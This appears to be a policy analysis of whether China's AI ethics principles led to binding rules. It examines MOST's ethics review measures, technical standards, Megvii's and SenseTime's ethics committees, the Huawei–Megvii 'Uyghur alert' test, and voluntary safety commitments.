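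In this setting, a ministry can consult many people, including those who wrote the ethics principles. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, from the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, fits this picture of ideas coming from many sources. Ding points out that the CAICT report, written in part by people affiliated with MIIT and the police ministry, draws on a German research centre's work on jailbreaks. He concludes that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow global AI governance closely, which leaves open whether any Chinese principle binds a developer. His report *Deciphering China's AI Dream* dates from 2018, before the first of the principles.

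DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on the July 2026 conference in Shanghai, includes some ideas at an earlier stage. One contributor asks whether humanoid robots should carry an identity number from manufacture to disposal, so that someone can check their safety and ethics in real time. This question, too, is about what future rules might contain and doesn't assess the existing principles.

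### The rules that did grow out of the ethics work

Sheehan starts from regulations that the CAC wrote, and MOST didn't sign the ones on recommendation algorithms or deep synthesis. His method would therefore miss any influence the ethics principles had on other kinds of rules.

Ethics review is the obvious candidate for a binding rule that the principles prepared. By early 2022 MOST, the ministry behind the 2019 principles, was encouraging leading technology companies to set up ethics committees and audit their own products. Its 2021 draft on research ethics led to the Opinions and then to the mandatory 2023 Review Measures. When a committee reviews an algorithm, it must now consider fairness and controllability, which are both among the 2019 principles.

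This case supports the view that principles prepare binding rules much better, but with complications. The MOST draft came out two months before the Ethical Norms, so the Norms can't have inspired it. The draft also covered the life sciences and medicine, which raise concerns of their own. Most likely, one ministry pursued the same aim through several documents at once, and the AI principles supplied part of the content. The values also changed less than the procedure. A company may now have a duty to ask whether its algorithm is fair, but the Measures don't define fairness any more precisely than the principles did.

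Sheehan expected in 2023 that MOST might regain influence as attention turned to the underlying technology, and that MIIT would probably gain influence as regulation moved from online content to industry. The forecast about MIIT has held up better in this area, since MIIT leads the 2026 AI Review Measures.

### Concordia AI's conditional verdict

The most direct assessments of ethics review come from Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety. In late 2023 it wrote that ethics review could become an important way for China to govern AI and make it safer. It thought the detail in the Measures suggested careful preparation and would make them easier to enforce. It added that the system's significance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it.

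A year later the organisation's Kwan Yee Ng gave a talk, *AI Policy in China*, that ranked Chinese policy from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. She discussed the CAC's rules, a possible national law, technical standards and local policies, but not the national ethics principles or ethics review. The talk was short, so the omission proves nothing by itself. But she named the algorithm registry as the tool that regulators could adapt to more dangerous AI. Developers must already assess their own systems when they register, and the CAC could ask them to include, for example, the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

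The ten agencies had finished the AI-specific measures by spring 2026, but Concordia was still withholding judgement. Its newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) described the final text as largely in line with the draft and said that "further implementation details" would determine the impact. Two and a half years after Concordia's first assessment, the potential was still mostly unrealized.

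The details in question are standards. CAICT and another standards institute have announced plans for standards on how to assess ethical risk, how committees and service centres should work, and what skills reviewers need. CAICT is also considering opening its own service centre, which would work under standards that CAICT helped write.

Standards have given a vague duty some force before. In October 2023 a national standards committee, TC260, published draft security requirements for generative AI. Under the draft, an assessor would sample 4,000 items from a model's training data, at least 96 percent of which had to be acceptable, and put 1,000 test questions to the model, with a pass rate of at least 90 percent. Sheehan reports that regulators had by then begun to treat registration almost like a licence, and withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. According to Ng, developers'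 self-assessments came to follow the technical document that TC260 issued in February 2024. Such a document matters to developers because they can't launch a product until the regulator is satisfied.

Ethics review is a weaker check because, for most projects, the company pays for the committee that approves or rejects them. A better standard wouldn't change that, but it would make it easier for an outsider to show that a committee had done its job badly.

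Guidance can also be dropped when a document is developed into a more authoritative one. The February 2024 document advised developers to watch for long-term risks such as deception and self-replication, but didn't specify tests for them. In May, TC260's first draft of a more authoritative national standard based on that document didn't mention these risks. TC260 addressed them again in a separate safety framework later that year.

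Concordia has joined TC260's new working group on AI safety and contributed a section to a volume that the Chinese Academy of Sciences organised. It therefore knows the system well and has some stake in its success, so its repeated refusal to call ethics review effective is more telling than the same caution from a critic would be.

### What the drafters wanted

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University and a member of the MOST expert committee, has more access to power than the modest status of the 2019 principles suggests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council and one of the policy entrepreneurs behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It traces the association to the concerns of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, about when the first principles appeared.

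In 2023 he publicly supported measures that went well beyond voluntary principles. He and another committee member, Gao Qiqi, co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with 22 others. The article warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. According to Concordia AI's summary, it called on governments to require the registration of frontier models and evaluate them for dangerous capabilities, and on large technology companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics. At least two of the committee's members, then, didn't think self-discipline was enough for the most advanced systems. This doesn't show that they planned the 2019 principles as a first step toward binding rules, because the article came four years later, after the arrival of ChatGPT.

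Zeng Yi's influence is harder to determine. Sheehan lists him with Xue among the academics who shape the Chinese debate, but doesn't trace any clause of the two CAC regulations to either man. The access that the drafters of the principles have to officials is well documented, but any role in wording the regulations is not.

### The law that has not arrived

If the principles were meant to lead to a law, that law is overdue. In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would begin preparing a national AI law, and Sheehan expected the law to build on existing regulations and cover AI as a whole. In 2024 Ng reported that a senior legislative official seemed to prefer flexible use of existing rules and local trials. In April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified law, one on the grounds that conditions were "not ripe".

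Legal scholars have kept writing drafts regardless. A third group, at Nanjing University, published its version on 9 April 2026. According to Concordia's newsletter, it is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the two earlier proposals, because the group wants a "basic law" that leaves the specifics to ministries. The draft would prohibit some uses of AI, including large-scale unlawful surveillance, and would limit the state's own use of AI, which the ethics review rules don't attempt. But much of what developers must do in practice would still depend on regulations that ministries wrote afterwards.

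## What companies and regulators have done

If the principles are mainly signals, companies can set up ethics committees that never interfere with sales. If the principles are a step towards binding rules, some committees should by now have refused or changed a project, and regulators should be checking on the committees. Published policies can't show which is true, because companies would be expected to have them in either case.

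When MERICS examined the industry in 2021, few companies had gone beyond publishing principles. Megvii was one of the few that had an ethics committee. Tencent's principles were the most detailed, and called for AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. They dated from 2018, a year before the Beijing AI Principles, so the Beijing principles can't have prompted them. MERICS couldn't tell whether company principles changed companies' research and development. It also found that companies were often reluctant to adopt safeguards that require time and money.

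### Megvii's committee

When Megvii filed for a share listing in Hong Kong on 25 August 2019, its prospectus had a separate section on AI ethics. Dai (2019) reported in *China facial recognition unicorn Megvii pledges to guard against weaponisation of AI* that the section contained a code of conduct and described a committee that would brief the board on its decisions and recommendations. Quartz reported, quoting the prospectus, that customers also had to promise not to use the technology for "any illegal or inappropriate purposes", including infringement of human rights.

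The filing came about ten weeks after the 2019 Governance Principles, which a Megvii executive had helped to write, so the principles may have influenced the committee. But protecting its reputation was a more pressing reason for Megvii to set one up. Fortune (2019) linked the committee and a new whistle-blowing procedure to this concern. Human Rights Watch had named Megvii in its report on the Xinjiang police app, and rumours followed that the United States would blacklist the company. According to the South China Morning Post, Human Rights Watch corrected the report the following month, saying that Megvii seemed not to have worked on the app and that the Megvii code in the app's login function had never been active.

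The committee was to oversee a business that depended heavily on public security. The Star (2019) reported that 73 percent of Megvii's revenue in the first half of 2019 came from what the company called "city IoT solutions", which helped government agencies and other clients with public safety and traffic management. A committee that was strict about surveillance would have questioned the company's main source of income just as the company was trying to sell shares.

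The prospectus listed Emmanuel Lagarrigue, the chief innovation officer of the French company Schneider Electric, as a member of the committee. He told the surveillance-industry publication IPVM that he "was never part of it". He said in IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) that Megvii approached him in mid-2019 and that he declined later that year, before the committee had been assembled. If his account is correct, Megvii named him to investors as a member although he had not agreed to serve and the committee had not yet been formed.

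This is strong evidence that the committee served to reassure investors, but weaker evidence of what it did once it met. MERICS understood that the committee made recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and whistle-blowers' reports, but could not establish what, if anything, the committee had changed.

### The "Uyghur alert"

IPVM's main finding was a confidential test report hosted on Huawei's own website. The report, dated 8 January 2018, described a joint test in which Megvii's facial-recognition software ran on Huawei's video system. The software passed tests of "basic functions" that included a "Uyghur alert", as well as a test of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity.

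Huawei told IPVM that this was only a test and had "not seen real-world application", and it deleted the document. Megvii said its products were not designed or customised to target or label ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. The report doesn't say whether or where the software was in use, so it proves only that the function existed and passed the test.

The test took place more than a year and a half before the prospectus, so no ethics committee could have stopped it. It also predated every Chinese AI ethics principle. It is fairer to judge the committee by whether it later had the function removed. Megvii's reply in December 2020 would have been a natural occasion to announce a removal, but the company didn't announce one then.

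Refusing would also have meant turning down what police customers wanted. In testimony to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, IPVM's Conor Healy (2021) argued that state policy had driven the spread of Uyghur detection. He cited a draft police standard, found in 2017, that listed "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur" as an attribute for face recognition to report. The ministry never published that draft, but Healy pointed to a similar standard that was published and said that public tenders routinely specified Uyghur detection. IPVM had identified a dozen police departments using it. The promise Megvii got from its customers would have been little help in these cases, because the software was legal in China and the customer was the police.

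The pressure on Megvii came largely from outside mainland China. In October 2019 the United States sanctioned it over the repression of Uyghurs. The following month the Hong Kong exchange queried its listing application, Caixin Global (2019) reported, but the queries were about how well it had disclosed the risk of sanctions. The listing did not go ahead. After IPVM's report, the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei, and a Huawei spokesman in Denmark resigned. China's Foreign Ministry called the report slander and defended the use of facial recognition in public places. The ministry's reaction suggests that a committee that had objected to the "Uyghur alert" could not have counted on official support.

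### What SenseTime's reviewers can stop

SenseTime, Megvii's larger rival in facial recognition, has published much more about how its ethics committee works. It set up the committee in 2020, before the 2023 Review Measures made such committees compulsory for some companies. A company vice-president, 张望 (Zhang Wang), chairs it, and the members include other executives and outside experts. A separate team reviews products. Zhang's foreword to SenseTime's *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025) describes ethics as part of the firm's strategy and daily business, and more than an added constraint.

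SenseTime's *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026) explains how the review works. The business team submits a self-assessment when it proposes a product, and the ethics team assigns one of five risk levels:

| Level | Which products | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| E4, prohibited | Products that violate the law or SenseTime's ethical principles | Redesign, or end the project |
| E3, high risk | Products that directly affect people's rights, product safety, fair markets, public safety or the environment | Strict review throughout |
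| E2, medium risk | Products with an indirect or potentially important effect on the same things | Dedicated assessment |
| E1, low risk | Products with no obvious effect on them | Mainly self-assessment |
| E0, no risk | Products without machine learning or other AI functions | No ethics review |

SenseTime's ethics team must approve a product before release. If the product fails, the business team must change and resubmit it. After release, the ethics team monitors or spot-checks products at levels E2 and E3. On paper, SenseTime's reviewers can therefore stop a product before or after release. No one has established that Megvii's reviewers have as much power.

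In its ethics chapters for 2024 and 2025, SenseTime doesn't report how many products reviewers rated E4, sent back or ended. It does publish many other figures. For 2025, it reports no product recalls for health or safety reasons, no customer complaints and an average of 13.8 hours of training per employee. It also reports that it had helped write 34 AI ethics standards by the end of 2024, and gives a total of more than 80 in the following year's report.

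The stock exchange's rules partly explain the choice of figures. Hong Kong's reporting code for listed companies includes the number of complaints and the share of products recalled, but has no matching item for ethics decisions. The reviewers may therefore have stopped some products without a figure being published. SenseTime may not want to reveal products it never launched, and a team that expects an E4 rating may change its design before anyone assigns one. But outsiders can't tell whether the committee constrains developers out of public view or approves everything.

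SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* says a third party examined the company's ethics rules, review platform, review standards and individual projects that year. Because the audit covered actual decisions, it could have helped show whether the rules constrain developers. But the chapter describing the audit doesn't give the findings, and says only that SenseTime would "reasonably optimize" its process in response.

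City surveillance would be the most telling case. SenseTime's principles include protecting human rights and privacy and using technology "without prejudice", so a tool for singling out an ethnic minority should get an E4 rating even if it is legal. MERICS linked SenseTime to such software in 2021. The company still sells SenseFoundry, a video-analysis platform for cities that it says is used in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Dubai and Singapore. The platform looks like an E3 product by SenseTime's definitions, since it directly affects public safety and people's rights. Reviewers could attach conditions to it under the published rules, such as removing a function or refusing a type of customer. A published example of such a condition would be better evidence of constraint than any description of the procedure.

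### Are regulators enforcing ethics review?

In 2025, SenseTime took part in a pilot run by MOST and the national market regulator to certify the management systems of ethics committees. The two bodies were therefore doing more than publishing rules. But certification of this kind normally checks whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, so a committee could pass without ever having refused a project.

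The company also reports no penalties for breaking any law or regulation in 2024 or 2025. It may have complied with the Review Measures, or nobody may have checked. An official may also have ordered it to correct a violation, which the company might not count as a penalty.

Measuring enforcement by counting published cases has the same problem. An ordinary violation of the 2023 Review Measures leads to little more than a correction order, so the public record would show little whether officials enforced the rules regularly or did nothing. A lack of reported penalties is therefore poor evidence that the rules have no force.

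MOST's registration platform would be a much better source, and three deadlines for annual reports to it have passed since the Measures took effect. The number of registered committees alone would show whether companies consider their own research "sensitive" enough to need one. The most useful figure would be the share of listed AI projects that outside experts rejected or sent back. A share close to zero might still mean that companies had dropped their worst ideas early, but it would put the burden of proof on those who think the reviews constrain anyone.

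Chinese health institutions had ethics committees well before most AI companies did, but in 2021 MERICS reported that committees in several provinces and cities lacked technical expertise in AI. Regulators mostly treated medical AI as medical equipment and tested it for data security and safety, which left out problems such as bias against particular groups of patients. Even with established committees, the health sector relied mostly on product regulation to control AI. A software company that sets up its first committee will probably have plenty of engineers but few people trained in ethics.

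Since April 2026, work on the AI Review Measures has focused mainly on building the capacity to carry out reviews. Alongside MIIT's pilot programme and the planned standards, researchers are building tools for reviewers. Fudan University's *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the launch of an AI system for ethics reviews in Shanghai on 17 July. A team led by the philosopher Wang Guoyu developed the system with two groups of computer scientists. Such a tool could help a small company that can't find enough qualified reviewers, but it could also make it easier to produce the paperwork for a project that the company has already decided to pursue.

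These preparations suggest that China is gradually building a working system, since a government that cared only about appearances would have less reason to certify committees or pay for pilots. But the companies under review play a large part in building it. In 2025 the chair of SenseTime's ethics committee became joint leader of the AI governance group in the national body that coordinates AI standards. The chair's experience may make the standards more practical, but the appointment also gives a company that has to pass ethics reviews a say in what future reviews will require.

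### Voluntary safety commitments

Chinese companies have also made promises about the most advanced AI models, separate from the ethics principles. In December 2024 the CAICT-led Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released the AI Safety Commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies had signed, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), they closely follow the commitments developers from around the world made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models.

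The same article found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. This finding is damaging, but it covers only the Seoul signatories, not all 17 companies in the Chinese scheme. AI Frontiers also described compliance among signatories worldwide as patchy, so part of the problem lies in voluntary commitments generally. The finding dates from 2025 and doesn't cover anything the companies have published since.

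In July 2025 companies renewed the Chinese commitments under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing risks from advanced models. DeepSeek did not sign this second round. AI Frontiers treats its absence as notable but gives no reason for it. DeepSeek broke no rule by staying out. The association was also poorly placed to check on the companies that did sign, since it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own.

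The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory provided one clear case of voluntary action that summer. Working with Concordia AI and under no regulatory requirement, it published a framework for managing severe risks and then used it to evaluate Chinese and foreign models. The evaluations used testing software from Britain's AI safety institute and included risks that Chinese researchers had rarely studied, such as strategic deception by AI systems. The methods came largely from international practice, so the case is better evidence of influence from foreign researchers than from China's 2019 principles.

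### How this compares with the CAC's rules

In April 2026, eight days after the AI Review Measures came out, the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Both texts are binding and deal with harm to users, but their requirements for developers are very different.

Under the Measures, a company's committee weighs human well-being, while the companion regulation forbids specific products. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* explains that companies may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. They must also provide separate modes for different age groups and obtain a parent's consent for users under 14. An official can check these requirements by opening the app, but would need the committee's records and a persuasive argument to show that it had given well-being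 too little weight.

The drafting history suggests that regulators expected companies to comply. The December 2025 draft required a human to take over the conversation in emergencies, such as when a user talked about suicide. The final regulation, in force since 15 July, instead requires companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI judged that the dropped requirements would have been hard to carry out at scale. Regulators would have had less reason to remove them if they didn't intend to enforce the rule. The change also shows that a binding rule can end up requiring less of companies than its drafters first wanted.

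The CAC also has stronger means of enforcement, such as blocking downloads and withholding registration, and these have influenced how companies organise themselves. SenseTime has a working group on the safety of generative AI products, sets red lines for data and content in its rules on large models, and runs a full safety assessment before launching products that generate content. In April 2025, it held an open day covering the protection of minors and AI ethics in response to a campaign by the CAC's Shanghai counterpart.

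The effect of the ethics principles is therefore hard to isolate. At SenseTime, ethics review takes place alongside checks on personal data, security and content, and the ethics team also looks at legal compliance. If the company dropped a chatbot because it might harm children, the ethics committee might have made the decision, but the company would also have had to consider the companion regulation. Showing that the principles made the difference would require a case in which the committee rejected a legal product that customers wanted and the regulator had no objection to.

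Courts have enforced limits on AI as well. In 2019 a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park over facial recognition at its entrance, and won. MERICS describes later lawsuits, and cities that fined companies for violating data privacy. These cases affected the companies and venues using the technology more directly than its developers, but they restricted where vendors could sell it. The plaintiffs relied on rights enforceable in court, which the ethics principles don't give them.
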